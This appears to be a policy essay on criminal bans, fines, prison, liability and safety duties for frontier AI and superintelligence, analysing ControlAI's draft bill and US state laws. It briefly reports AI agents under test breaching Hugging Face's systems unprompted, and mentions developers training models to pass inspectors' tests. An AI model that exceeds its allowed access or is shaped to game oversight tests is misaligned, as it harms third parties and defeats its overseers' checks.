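ControlAI's draft counts any activity designed to materially improve a dangerous skill as an activity designed to facilitate superintelligence. A security firm might train an AI system to break into its clients' networks, with their permission, so that the clients can repair the weaknesses. If the system can work without human direction and could also break into other networks, the firm is deliberately improving the system's ability to attack. The firm could then be guilty of the most serious offence in the bill, although it has no interest in superintelligence. It could not argue that its work was beneficial or an adjunct to other research.

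Safety researchers have a similar problem. A researcher may want to train a small model that deceives its users into harming themselves, to study how a model might do this. The draft also tells courts to disregard some safety work when they decide whether a developer was reckless. Courts may give credit for extra precautions that prevent a superintelligence, but not for precautions that manage the risks once one exists, such as an emergency shutdown system, however good it is.

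The draft contains some protection against excessive restriction. A system counts as having a dangerous skill only if it can use that skill with little or no meaningful human direction, so a drug-design program controlled by chemists would not count. The precautions must be proportionate to the risk, which matters because the draft defines an AI system broadly enough to include a spam filter. The home secretary must also explain to Parliament why she thinks the precautions restrict no more than necessary.

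These provisions limit the rules that ministers make but not the main offence, which is where the problem lies. The smallpox law offers a remedy. It has no general exemption for research but lets an official authorize particular work. A licence for security testing and safety research, with inspections, would let useful projects continue without letting every developer claim a research exemption. Casar has said that the American bill would not pause all AI and that he hopes the technology will bring medical breakthroughs. That assurance depends on rules that would be written by a department that does not yet exist.

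Others who fear superintelligence still think a ban is too blunt. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that Sanders and Casar deserved credit for taking the danger seriously, but called for "a more measured approach".

### The objection that developers would move or hide

ControlAI's draft would not stop a company from avoiding the ban by moving to a country without one. An offence occurs only if a substantial part of the technical, computational, operational or organizational work takes place in Britain. A London company that rented computers overseas might still be liable because its managers worked in London, but it would not be liable if they moved abroad too.

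Weapons law shows that a legislature can prohibit conduct outside its territory. The Atomic Energy Act applies to people inside or outside the United States, and the biological weapons offence covers American citizens who commit it abroad. A ban on superintelligence could likewise apply to a country's own citizens abroad, which would make relocation much less attractive to executives who hoped to return. It would not cover foreign developers who had never lived there.

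Whether relocation defeats a ban depends on how much work moves abroad and how dangerous it is there. Suppose a ban stops half of all dangerous development and drives the other half abroad. If the work becomes twice as dangerous, perhaps because oversight is weaker there, the total risk is unchanged. If it is as dangerous as before, the risk halves. Distance does not protect a country from extinction, so a ban reduces its extinction risk only if the total risk falls. Distance might help with smaller disasters.

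By this standard an American ban would do far more than a British one, because most of the leading frontier developers are American and would have to move much more of their staff and equipment. A British ban could do little directly, and its supporters seem to agree, since ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* describes a domestic prohibition as a first step toward an international agreement. The draft would oblige the government to seek one, and the American bill would have the new department and the State Department do the same. Casar told reporters that some people, including some in the tech industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without such an agreement. Their worry is reasonable, but if a government waits for every rival to agree before it acts, each rival has a reason to wait too.

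Hiding is a different problem because it reduces the high chance of detection that makes act-based penalties efficient. The executive in the earlier example faced a 50 percent chance of detection, so a punishment worth $100 million was enough.

| Chance that officials detect the release | Punishment needed to deter a $50 million gain |
|---|---|
| 50% | $100 million |
| 10% | $500 million |
| 1% | $5 billion |

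If officials detect only one secret project in 100, the penalty for the prohibited act must be as large as one imposed only after a catastrophe. The only remaining advantage of punishing the act is that the courts still exist to do it.

A ban therefore needs investigators as much as punishments. ControlAI's draft would require companies that supply computing power to report customers they suspected of breaking the law, and it would let inspectors enter laboratories and test models. These measures should work fairly well against the largest projects, which need huge numbers of specialized chips. They would work less well against a small team that made an existing model more dangerous, since that needs much less computing power.

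Employees may be the best source of information about secret projects. Such a project needs skilled people who are willing to break the law and keep quiet, and some people with those skills already think the work should stop. The Los Angeles Times reports that current employees of AI companies endorsed the American bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. A prohibition gives such people a crime to report, which a fee for risky development would not.

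## Choosing a punishment other than money

Once a legislature has forbidden a dangerous release, it must decide how to punish violators. Economists who study punishment recommend fines first, and prison only where fines cannot be made large enough to deter. Their case for prison depends much more on offenders' wealth and how often the authorities catch them than on how severe the harm would be.

### Where fines run out

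A fine moves money from the offender to the public, which can spend it. A prison sentence mostly destroys value, because the prisoner loses years of life and taxpayers pay for the guards. If a fine and a sentence would deter equally well, the fine wastes less. *The optimal use of fines and imprisonment* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1984) concludes that courts should use the fine to its "maximum feasible extent" before considering prison as an addition. *Economic Analysis of Public Law Enforcement and Criminal Law* (Shavell, 2003) gives the example of a person with $30,000 who faces a $20,000 fine and two years in prison. A $30,000 fine and perhaps one year would deter him just as much with less time in prison.

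Shavell (1985), in *Criminal Law and the Optimal Use of Nonmonetary Sanctions as a Deterrent*, argues that the case for prison is stronger when the offender has few assets, has a good chance of escaping punishment, or stands to gain a lot from the act. Each of these makes it more likely that the fine needed to deter him exceeds what he owns. The probability and size of the harm also matter, because they determine whether preventing the act is worth the cost of running prisons.

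| What favors prison | A developer worth $1 trillion | One of its executives |
|---|---|---|
| Few assets | Could pay a $40 billion fine | Could not pay a $100 million fine |
| A good chance of escape | A huge training run is hard to hide | Her part in the decision may be easier to hide |
| A large gain from the act | $20 billion | $50 million |
| A probable and serious harm | The same for both | The same for both |

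The developer's figures come from the earlier example of a forbidden release, where a fine just above $40 billion was enough. The company can pay that, so Shavell's conditions give no reason to look beyond a fine for the company itself, even though it could never pay for a catastrophe. The better argument for using prison against catastrophic risk is that the people who make the decisions own far less than the company does, not, as some people argue, that no developer could pay for the harm.

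Cost is also a weak argument against prison here. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Public Enforcement of Law*, note that if everyone obeys a rule, the mix of fines and prison doesn't matter, because courts never impose either. Shavell (1987), in *The Optimal Use of Nonmonetary Sanctions as a Deterrent*, adds that real courts have imperfect information, so they will punish some people in practice. But only a few hundred people will probably have the authority to release a frontier model, and imprisoning a handful of them would cost almost nothing compared with a catastrophe. The serious drawbacks are punishing the wrong people and changing how everyone else behaves.

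### A fine that somebody else can pay

If a court fines a manager $10 million, her employer can pay it for her. If the court fines the company instead, the company can take the money out of her bonus. Polinsky and Shavell infer that it makes no difference which one the court fines, as long as both can pay and bargain freely. If the manager cannot pay the full fine, fining her alone lets both escape part of the penalty, so the court should fine the company for the rest.

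A manager must serve her own prison sentence, whereas her company can pay her fine. Polinsky and Shavell use this difference to explain why prison may be useful even when the company can afford the best possible fine. The company can punish employees only with financial penalties or dismissal, which may not be enough to stop them from rigging bids. The threat of jail adds a deterrent that the company cannot impose itself.

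A legislature could forbid companies from reimbursing fines, but a company could get around that by paying a higher salary in advance. It could also pay in advance for the risk of prison. Suppose an executive would accept a 50 percent chance of life in prison for $220 million. A company expecting $20 billion from a release could pay her with about 1 percent of that money. The offer would be risky, because the executive could report it to the police and the company would also have to pay many other people to keep quiet. Even so, prison for managers cannot replace a large fine on the company, because a company that faces no penalty of its own will keep looking for somebody willing to take the risk.

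### How long a sentence has to be

In the earlier example, a chief executive would gain $50 million from a forbidden release, and officials detected half of all such releases, so the punishment had to be as bad for her as losing $100 million. Suppose a court can take at most $40 million from her, and she would give up $10 million to avoid each year in prison. The court would then have to fine her $40 million and imprison her for six years to make up the remaining $60 million.

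This assumes that the court cannot recover the $50 million, perhaps because she has moved it abroad or because much of the gain was fame. If the court could take that money too, she would lose $90 million before going to prison, and one year would be enough. Tracing an offender's profits can therefore shorten the necessary prison term by five years.

The deterrent effect of prison is also limited. If she has 40 years left to live, a life sentence is as bad for her as losing $400 million, and the fine brings her total loss to $440 million. If the chance of detection is one half, the expected penalty is $220 million, so no sentence will deter her from a release worth more than that to her. An early investor in a successful AI company could easily have more at stake.

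| Punishment | Largest gain it deters if officials detect 10% of releases | If they detect 50% | If they detect 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 million fine and 6 years | $10 million | $50 million | $90 million |
| $40 million fine and 20 years | $24 million | $120 million | $216 million |
| $40 million fine and life | $44 million | $220 million | $396 million |

Six years with a 50 percent chance of detection deters more than life with a 10 percent chance. The table probably overstates how well long sentences deter, because it treats every year in prison as equally bad. Shavell thinks the early years may be the worst, since a prisoner suffers the disgrace and much of the brutality at the start, and people care less about years far in the future. Suppose the executive would pay $30 million to avoid the first year and $6 million to avoid each later one. Six years is still as bad for her as losing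 $60 million, but a life sentence is now as bad as losing $264 million instead of $400 million. The largest gain the law can deter at a detection rate of one half falls from $220 million to $152 million.

This also undermines Becker's advice to save money on detection and punish severely, at least for prison. In Shavell's example, lawmakers lengthen a prison sentence from five years to 20. If every year were equally bad for offenders, the authorities could cut the chance of punishment from 40 percent to 10 percent and deter just as many people. If later years matter less to them, the authorities might only be able to cut it to 15 percent. Counting those who are never punished, offenders would then serve an average of three years instead of two, so society would pay for more imprisonment without deterring more people.

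A lawmaker who wants more deterrence in AI should therefore fund more inspectors before lengthening prison sentences. A useful provision in ControlAI's draft would let inspectors test a developer's model without the company watching or recording the tests, which would make it harder for the company to train a model to pass them.

Some people cannot be deterred by any penalty. An executive who believes that her model will cure all disease may value its release at far more than $220 million. Shavell's theory implies that punishing someone who cannot be deterred only adds the cost of the punishment to the harm. But the theory leaves out another function of punishment, which is to prevent a dangerous person from doing harm again. Polinsky and Shavell call this incapacitation and point out that it does not require prison. A state can take away a bad driver's licence or a company's right to operate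 in a market.

Disqualification of this kind suits AI development well. A person barred from working on frontier models cannot lawfully get access to the computers she would need, and companies would be reluctant to hire her. It costs the public very little, and it takes away what someone who believes in her project wants most. Shavell would have courts choose among nonmonetary punishments by comparing how unpleasant each is with the burden it places on society, and he suggests that publicity can be very effective against people who value their reputations. An obvious weakness of disqualification is that it comes after the first offence.

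### The penalties in the two bills

The American and British proposals both include prison for individuals, but they treat companies very differently. The American column below is based on the summary that Sanders and Casar issued with their first announcement.

| | American summary | ControlAI's draft for Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Up to 20 years in prison | Up to life in prison |
| Companies | "Corporate death penalty" | A fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater, and further daily fines for a continuing offence |
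| The AI system | A new federal agency supervises its destruction | The court orders its forfeiture and destruction |

Sanders and Casar compare their 20-year maximum with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. If a year in prison is equivalent to a $10 million fine for the executive, 20 years is equivalent to $200 million and a life sentence to $400 million. Neither document specifies a fine for individuals, although general sentencing law in both countries lets courts add one. By the economists' reasoning, a court should add a fine, since every $10 million it collects could shorten the executive's sentence by a year.

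None of these penalties is a price in the legal sense, because paying one does not entitle anybody to continue. But a company that weighs expected gains against expected penalties can still treat a penalty as a price if it is small enough. Suppose a developer has a turnover of $50 billion a year. The largest fine under ControlAI's draft, 10 percent of turnover, would be $5 billion. If the forbidden release earns $20 billion and the chance of conviction is one in two, the expected fine is $2.5 billion, and the company comes out $17.5 billion ahead on average. For the expected fine to equal the $20 billion gain, the fine would have to be $40 billion, which would require a turnover of $400 billion.

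The fine is also weak against a new company. A start-up with no sales and $5 billion of investors' money could be fined at most £18 million, because 10 percent of its sales would be zero. The founders would still face prison, but their investors would lose very little through the fine. A maximum that included a share of the company's market value, or of its spending on the forbidden project, would close this gap.

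The daily fine comes closest to a price. It can reach 5 percent of the company's average daily turnover, which is about $7 million a day for the developer with $50 billion in annual turnover. If the forbidden system brings in $20 million a day, the company can pay the fine out of those earnings and keep running it. Only the threat of prison or an order to stop then gives it a reason to shut the system down.

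Forfeiture may be a larger threat than the fine. The draft requires the court to confiscate anything relevant to the offence that someone used to develop the forbidden system, including model weights (the numbers that encode what a model has learned), training data and computing equipment. A developer that trained the system in a $30 billion data centre could lose the data centre. The court must then order the destruction of everything it confiscated, except what is needed as evidence. Destroying the model makes sense, but destroying the data centre is wasteful because the government could sell it. The draft also makes no exception for equipment that belongs to somebody else, such as a cloud company that rented out its computers without knowing what they would be used for.

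Destroying the model is the least price-like penalty in either proposal, because the company cannot pay to keep the system, however much it is worth. Destruction also protects people even if the threat of it deterred nobody. But it works only if officials find every copy, and someone can copy model weights in hours and send them abroad. The British draft orders destruction after a conviction, which could take years, so officials would have to rely on its suspension notices and emergency directions to contain a dangerous system until then.

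The American summary does not define "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means forcing a company to dissolve. For the trillion-dollar developer, losing everything would be 25 times the $40 billion fine that would have been enough. Hospitals and businesses would lose the company's harmless products, and shareholders who had no part in the decision would lose their investment. These losses could be smaller if a court sold the company's lawful businesses as going concerns. Prosecutors and judges might also hesitate to destroy a large employer, and a penalty that nobody expects them to use deters less than a smaller one they would use routinely.

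Severe penalties create another problem if they apply to every breach. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a kidnapper who is deciding whether to kill the victim. If kidnapping already carries the maximum sentence, the law gives him no reason to let the victim live. Economists call the incentive to choose the lesser crime marginal deterrence. A company that faces dissolution for breaking the American pause by a week has no further penalty to fear if it goes on to build a superintelligence. ControlAI's draft handles this better for individuals. It sets life imprisonment as the maximum and requires judges to consider the offender's role, control over the project, efforts to reduce the risk, and cooperation.

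### What happens when governments punish companies

Most of this reasoning is theoretical, and the evidence on corporate crime supports only part of it. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014), a systematic review for the Campbell Collaboration, summarized 106 studies of measures such as new laws, fines and arrests, company inspections, and combinations of these. Simpson and colleagues searched for studies in the summer of 2012, so the review doesn't cover later research. New laws had a small deterrent effect on companies. There was too little data to determine whether they deter individuals, and the case for imprisoning executives depends on whether they do.

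Four of the same researchers then pooled the results statistically in *What Works?* (Schell-Busey et al., 2016), using 58 studies that gave 80 estimates of how much a measure had reduced offending. They compared laws, punitive sanctions, regulatory policy (which includes inspections) and combinations of these. Of the measures used alone, only regulatory policy significantly deterred companies, and that result varied with the type of study. Combinations consistently had a significant effect.

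In a published reply, *In Search of Donald Campbell*, Braithwaite (2016) praised the work as diligent and thought specialists would be surprised by how many useful studies it had found, but he saw limits in most of its tests. One limit that matters particularly for AI is that the studies measure the penalties companies actually faced, which were mostly far below life imprisonment or dissolution. A finding that ordinary punishments do little on their own is therefore not strong evidence about punishments that severe.

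The pattern does fit the calculation of the executive's sentence, since punishment has little effect unless somebody is looking for violations. Shavell cites similar evidence about crime in general, noting that crime rose markedly during police strikes and that tax evasion fell after audits and penalties increased. He also reports that some studies find only small effects, and that crime may fall after longer sentences simply because more offenders are in prison.

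Britain has a criminal offence aimed at reckless bank executives. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, according to City AM's *Jail bankers for failure?* (2016), many people concluded that senior bankers had escaped personal responsibility for the failure of their banks. Section 36 of the *Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013* therefore made it a crime for a senior manager to take a decision that causes a bank to fail, or to make no attempt to prevent one when they could have. The offence came into force on 7 March 2016 and carries a maximum sentence of seven years.

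A prosecutor has to prove that the manager knew the decision might cause the failure, that her conduct fell far below what could reasonably be expected of a person in her position, and that the decision actually caused the failure. If a bank collapses because of property loans that three committees approved over six years, the prosecutor has to find one decision that caused the collapse and a manager who foresaw that it might. An article in the Law Gazette, a magazine for solicitors, predicted that the limits in the Act would prevent a wave of prosecutions. City AM's headline called the offence "an unworkable paper tiger".

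These are lawyers' and commentators' forecasts, and a count of prosecutions would not prove them right. Few banks fail, so a shortage of cases could mean that the offence makes managers more careful, that prosecutors could not prove it, or that no bank failed in a way the offence covers. The offence is more useful as a warning about drafting, because it has the usual weaknesses of a harm-based penalty and also requires prosecutors to trace a disaster to one person's decision. ControlAI's draft avoids both problems by punishing the development itself.

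### Whether people would hide their accidents

Suppose an engineer discovers that a new model can break into other companies' networks, and the law threatens the people responsible with life in prison. She may tell nobody. A harsh law gives her the strongest reason to keep quiet early on, when officials most need to know about a dangerous model because they can still contain it.

Economists propose punishing people less if they report themselves. Polinsky and Shavell imagine a $1,000 fine that offenders have a 10 percent chance of paying, so the expected fine is $100. If the law charges $95 to anyone who confesses, offenders will confess, and the law deters almost as well as before. Officials also save the cost of investigating. Polinsky and Shavell (2008) add in *law, public enforcement of* that early notice can limit the harm, as when a company reports an oil spill in time for others to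 contain it.

The same method works for the chief executive. Suppose the law raises her sentence from six years to seven. Together with the $40 million fine, the punishment is as bad for her as losing $110 million, and at a detection rate of one half her expected penalty for staying silent is $55 million. If she confesses, the law could offer her a $40 million fine and 15 months in prison, which is as bad for her as losing $52.5 million. She would rather confess than stay silent, and she would rather obey than do either, because the release earns her only $50 million.

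But whether she accepts the offer depends on her chance of being caught. If she thinks officials have only a 5 percent chance of finding out, silence has an expected cost of $5.5 million, and she will confess only if the penalty for confessing is lower than that. A penalty that low would not deter the release, so a government that rarely catches offenders has to choose between deterring them and getting them to confess.

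Accidents are easier, because a legislature can give full immunity to people who broke the law by accident without rewarding those who broke it deliberately. ControlAI's draft requires the home secretary to create a self-reporting scheme for accidental results, and to reduce the liability of people who provide evidence against others before they come under investigation themselves. People must show that they took certain precautions to benefit from the scheme. This condition is reasonable, but it excludes engineers whose teams skipped a precaution, and they have the most to hide.

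Two details of the draft weaken the promise further. The Act would take effect three months after it became law, but the government would have six months to set up the scheme, so for up to three months people could face life in prison with no protected way to report an accident. The whistleblower clause also offers immunity from prosecution only "under this Part", meaning the part on enforcement. The offence of developing a superintelligence is in a different part, so, read literally, the immunity doesn't cover it. A legislature should fix both points before enacting the draft, because lawyers advising engineers would notice them.

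The draft also punishes concealment too lightly, and the penalty should be closer to that of the crime being hidden. Giving officials false information or destroying records carries up to two years in prison. Suppose an executive already faces life for developing a forbidden system, and deleting the records would cut the chance of her conviction from 50 percent to 30 percent. Deleting them would reduce her expected punishment by the equivalent of $80 million. Even if the court were certain to add the full two years, the extra penalty would be equivalent to only $20 million.

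### Whether careful people would leave

A careful person has more to fear from prison than a careless one, even if both intend to obey the law, because courts make mistakes. Polinsky and Shavell show that two kinds of mistake weaken deterrence. Let *p* be the probability that officials investigate a person, *f* the penalty, *a* the chance that a court acquits a guilty person and *c* the chance that it convicts an innocent one. A person breaks the law if the gain exceeds

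*(1 − a − c) p f*

Wrongful convictions weaken deterrence because people who obey the law may be punished anyway, so they have less to lose by breaking it. In the executive's case, *p* is one half and *f* is $100 million. If courts acquit 20 percent of the guilty and convict 10 percent of the innocent, the law deters only violations that would gain the executive less than $35 million, down from $50 million. Restoring the $50 million threshold would take a sentence of a little over ten years instead of six.

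Those mistakes also affect who takes the job. With the same figures, a manager who obeys the law has a 5 percent chance of a $40 million fine and six years in prison. Suppose a careful candidate would pay $20 million to avoid a year in prison, and a bolder one would pay only $2 million. The risk is equivalent to losing $8 million for the careful candidate and $2.6 million for the bolder one. If the company offers an extra $5 million, only the bolder candidate accepts, so the company hires the person whom prison deters less. For him the full punishment is equivalent to losing $52 million, so the expected penalty is $26 million, and he would go ahead with a release worth $50 million to him.

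The objection is good if innocent people run a serious risk of conviction. A 5 percent risk is much higher than any decent system would tolerate. If the risk were one in 1,000, the difference between the two candidates would be about $100,000, which is too little to influence who takes a senior job at a frontier developer. The objection is therefore mainly a reason to define the offence clearly, offer advance approval, and put the burden of proof on the prosecution. Polinsky and Shavell similarly conclude that governments may do well to spend money on reducing errors.

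The effect of driving careful people away also depends on which projects they leave. If they leave a forbidden project, the law is working, because the project needs their skills. The loss is greater if they leave lawful work that is close to what the law forbids, such as testing whether a model can help make a pathogen. Shavell describes a lost hiker who is afraid to enter an empty cabin to phone for help because a court might treat him as a burglar. A safety researcher who avoids dangerous models for fear of prosecution is in the same position, and a licence to do the work would help her more than a shorter prison sentence.

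### Whether managers should go to prison without clear fault

Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine in American law, a manager can be guilty of certain offences because she had the authority to prevent a violation and did not, even if she took no part in it and knew nothing about it. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president after inspectors found rats in a warehouse. He had delegated the cleaning to others and was fined $250. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month prison sentences under the doctrine for two egg producers, a father and son, whose company's eggs had spread salmonella, although prosecutors had not shown that either man knew the eggs were contaminated.

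Supporters of the doctrine can cite Segerson and Tietenberg (1992), who observe that when employees and managers create a risk together, it may be hard to decide how much each should answer for. In a company with thousands of staff, an executive can arrange not to hear bad news, and the doctrine gives her a reason to ask about problems.

Shavell's theory nevertheless implies that prison should not be combined with strict liability, which applies regardless of fault. Society loses so much by imprisoning people that the law should avoid doing it, and under a fault rule anyone can escape prison by behaving well. Under strict liability, some people would go to prison however careful they had been, and imprisoning them would deter no wrongdoing. Fines have this problem to a lesser degree, because society loses much less by fining a blameless company than by imprisoning a blameless person.

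Neither superintelligence bill adopts the doctrine, since both require at least recklessness from the main offender. ControlAI's draft comes close to it for everybody else, because an individual partly responsible for a company's offence has to prove her own innocence. A better rule for executives would match the punishment to what the prosecution can prove. An executive who knowingly ordered a forbidden release would face years in prison, while one who failed to ask obvious questions would face disqualification or at most a few months in prison. If the first months in prison are the worst, even a short sentence would give most executives a strong reason to ask those questions.

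## Dividing the work between liability and criminal law

Only the few people who can order or carry out a forbidden project face the threat of prison, but most of the harm AI does will come from lawful work. Lawmakers therefore have to decide which harms to leave to civil lawsuits, which risks to reduce with safety duties, and which conduct to forbid.

### Where each instrument belongs

Liability is suited to a harm that a court can trace to a developer and that the developer or its insurer can pay for, such as the misread hospital scan. The family collects damages, and the developer decides how much to spend on making the model more accurate.

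Safety duties suit a risk that is too large to compensate but that known precautions can reduce. A law can require a developer to guard a dangerous model against theft and fine the developer for failing to, even if no one steals the model. Criminal prohibition suits conduct that would do more harm than good even with every known precaution.

Suppose a release would bring the public $20 billion in benefits but has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a $100 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $100 billion, so the law should forbid the release. If engineers then found a safeguard that cut the chance to 0.01 percent, the expected harm would fall to $10 billion, and the law should allow the release and require the safeguard. If later tests showed that the safeguard usually failed, the law should forbid the release again.

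The division of work between liability and safety duties should also change in response to other evidence. Liability could do more if insurers began to sell much larger policies, or if dangerous models reliably caused small accidents before large ones. It should do less if victims often could not discover that an AI system had harmed them. Officials can require a precaution once they know it works, but while nobody knows what works, liability gives developers a reason to find out.

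A breach of a safety duty can lead to a fine or to prison. An oversight calls for a fine, while an executive who orders staff to skip a required test and cover it up has committed something closer to fraud. Officials should also watch what companies do after paying. If a company pays the same fine every year and continues the breach, it is treating the fine as a fee, and the legislature should raise the fine or threaten the managers with personal penalties.

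### The dispute over tort law

Tort law is the part of civil law that lets injured people sue for damages. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) give it an important but subsidiary role, filling the gap until a government regulates frontier AI and supporting regulation afterward. Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability should be the main way to govern AI and that regulation should fill the gaps.

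Both sides agree that tort law already applies to developers. Anyone who carelessly causes physical injury or property damage may owe damages, and a court can decide a case about a new technology without waiting for an agency to update its rules. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that courts in 50 states would be harder for an industry to influence than a single regulator.

Their main reason for the subsidiary role is that a company cannot pay more than it has. They also point out that judges sometimes limit damages that seem enormous, and that a victim may never learn that AI was involved. If a criminal uses a model to steal a woman's bank password, she may not know which model he used, or that he used one at all. Lawsuits can take years, and most end in settlements that create no precedent. Some harms, such as election interference, are hard to treat as an injury to anyone in particular.

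Van der Merwe and colleagues also worry that liability lets the most optimistic company decide how much risk everyone faces. Consider five developers, each worth $1 trillion, that could each release a similar model and earn $20 billion. Each will go ahead if it thinks the chance of ruin is below 2 percent. Suppose the true chance is 4 percent and the developers estimate it at 1, 3, 4, 5 and 7 percent. Their average estimate is right, but the developer that estimates 1 percent releases its model while the other four hold back. A safety duty would apply to all five regardless of their estimates.

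Weil answers most of these points. Legislation could establish strict liability before any case reached a court, so developers would not have to wait for precedents. Compulsory insurance would mean that an insurer, likely to be more cautious than an optimistic developer, also assessed the risk. Near-miss damages would make developers pay for the risk of catastrophes too large to compensate. Weil also argues that regulators have to estimate risk too, but earlier and with less information than a jury.

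Weil's strongest argument concerns precautions that nobody has invented yet. A regulator can compel companies to adopt established practices, but it has few ways to make them look for better ones. Strict liability gives them a reason to look, because a company that finds a cheap way to prevent accidents keeps the savings. Van der Merwe and colleagues accept that strict liability gives especially clear incentives to go beyond what regulators require, but they worry that it might discourage useful AI work whose benefits go mostly to other people. Weil would subsidize such work directly.

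Weil also claims that developers who expect to pay for harm would probably take clearly worthwhile precautions without regulation. That is plausible for harms they can pay for, but it fails for the largest ones. A test that cut the chance of a $100 trillion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points would be worth $100 billion to society, but only $1 billion to a developer that could lose no more than $1 trillion. If the test cost $2 billion, the developer would skip it. Weil concedes that near-miss damages work badly if smaller accidents are unlikely to happen before a catastrophe.

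Weil concedes other limits too. The cheapest ways to prevent small accidents may do little to prevent large ones, and some developers may not be able to keep out hackers who work for a foreign government. A court also could not plausibly blame a company for publishing a powerful model if the model merely helped rivals catch up and the resulting competition made everybody careless. He would allow some direct regulation for such cases.

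The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether dangerous systems show warning signs before they cause serious harm. OpenAI's models have shown many during tests, as in the Hugging Face case, which supports Weil's position on loss of control. But those signs provide little evidence about whether a model that could help someone make a pathogen would first cause a small accident. The case for safety duties over liability is therefore stronger for that risk.

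### Prices and sanctions in current law

The clearest recent proposal for a price comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. In *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, Tsalidis (2026) argues that the strict liability rule for other extremely hazardous activities should apply to the most powerful AI models. Tsalidis's model bill, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, would make frontier developers pay for catastrophic harm however careful they had been. The harm would have to include at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion of property damage within a year, or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. A developer could not argue in its defence that its model had acted on its own.

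The bill also lets a state's attorney general seek civil penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no cap if the harm involves critical infrastructure. These penalties fit poorly with the rest of the bill, because strict liability does not prohibit any conduct, so a developer would not break a rule by training a model. A $5 million penalty would also add only half a percent to $1 billion in damages. The larger gap is that the bill does not require insurance, so a developer would still pay no more than it owned.

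Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, reports that Illinois Senate Bill 3444 would have freed developers from liability for killing or seriously injuring 100 or more people, or for doing more than $1 billion of property damage, unless they had acted intentionally or recklessly. The bill would also have required developers to publish a safety plan, but it contained no means of enforcing one. A negligent developer would have owed full compensation for $900 million of property damage but nothing for $1.1 billion, so it would have had little legal reason to stop a large accident from getting worse.

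OpenAI supported the bill in April 2026, and Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card". OpenAI later changed its position. Its representative told the Illinois Senate in May that the company did not support the liability shield and had backed the bill for other reasons (Miller, 2026, *It's just a bill*). Both companies endorsed a different bill, Senate Bill 315, which requires large developers to follow a published safety framework and hire outside auditors. The governor signed it in July (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

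CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* gives the Illinois law's maximum penalty as $3 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, which creates no new right for private citizens to sue. Legislators modeled it on California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which also require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to assess and reduce the dangers, and the European Commission can fine them for intentional or negligent breaches.

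| Measure | Price or sanction | Amount | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute model bill | Price, with penalties added | Full damages, plus up to $5 million per violation | Proposed to state legislatures in July 2026 |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Removes the price for the largest harms | Nothing, unless the developer was reckless or acted intentionally | Not law; Illinois enacted SB 315 |
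| Illinois SB 315 | Sanction | Up to $3 million per violation | Signed, takes effect in 2028 |
| California SB 53 | Sanction | Up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Sanction | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Sanction | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater | Commission able to fine since August 2026 |

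### When a capped fine becomes a fee

New York's penalty increases for repeat violations, as sanctions normally do, but it still works as a fee if a developer saves more by breaking the rule than it pays in penalties.

Whether a penalty is large enough to deter a violation depends on the duty. Publishing a safety framework might cost a developer $300,000 in staff time, so a $1 million penalty is enough if the chance of paying it is above 30 percent. Following the framework can cost far more. For example, a developer might have promised to finish a certain test before any release, and the test would delay a new model by a month and cost $200 million in sales. A $1 million penalty in California would be half a percent of what the developer saves by breaking its promise, and a $3 million penalty in Illinois would be 1.5 percent.

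The European fine is a much stronger deterrent. For a developer with a turnover of $50 billion, 3 percent is $1.5 billion, which outweighs the $200 million saving if the chance of paying the fine is above about 13 percent. The fine would still not deter the release that earns $20 billion. For conduct that profitable, the Commission's power to make a developer restrict or withdraw a model is a better instrument.

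Daily penalties have the same weakness. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, describes a proposed American law that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to shut down a dangerous model. Defying the order could cost $20 million a day. The bill would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from such systems. A company at that threshold earns about $1.4 million a day and could not pay for long, but one that earns $50 billion a year takes in $137 million a day and could pay indefinitely.

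A cap on fines matters less if a regulator can count one course of conduct as many violations, or if a violation has other consequences. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts treat the violation of a safety rule as powerful evidence of negligence. A violation that brings a $1 million fine could therefore also lead to a much larger damages award if somebody was hurt. If nobody was hurt, the company pays only the fine. A legislature that wants a company to take costly precautions should tie the maximum fine to the company's turnover or its gain from the violation, and let a court order the company to stop.

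### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Nobody had told them to. In November, California sued OpenAI over this and other incidents. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

**Liability for the breach.** Hugging Face's loss was apparently small for an attack by hundreds of agents. According to an account quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets. Hugging Face also had to investigate and repair its systems. Suppose that the breach cost the company $5 million in total, and that safeguards costing $20 million would have prevented it. Suppose also that agents out of control in this way had a 0.01 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster.

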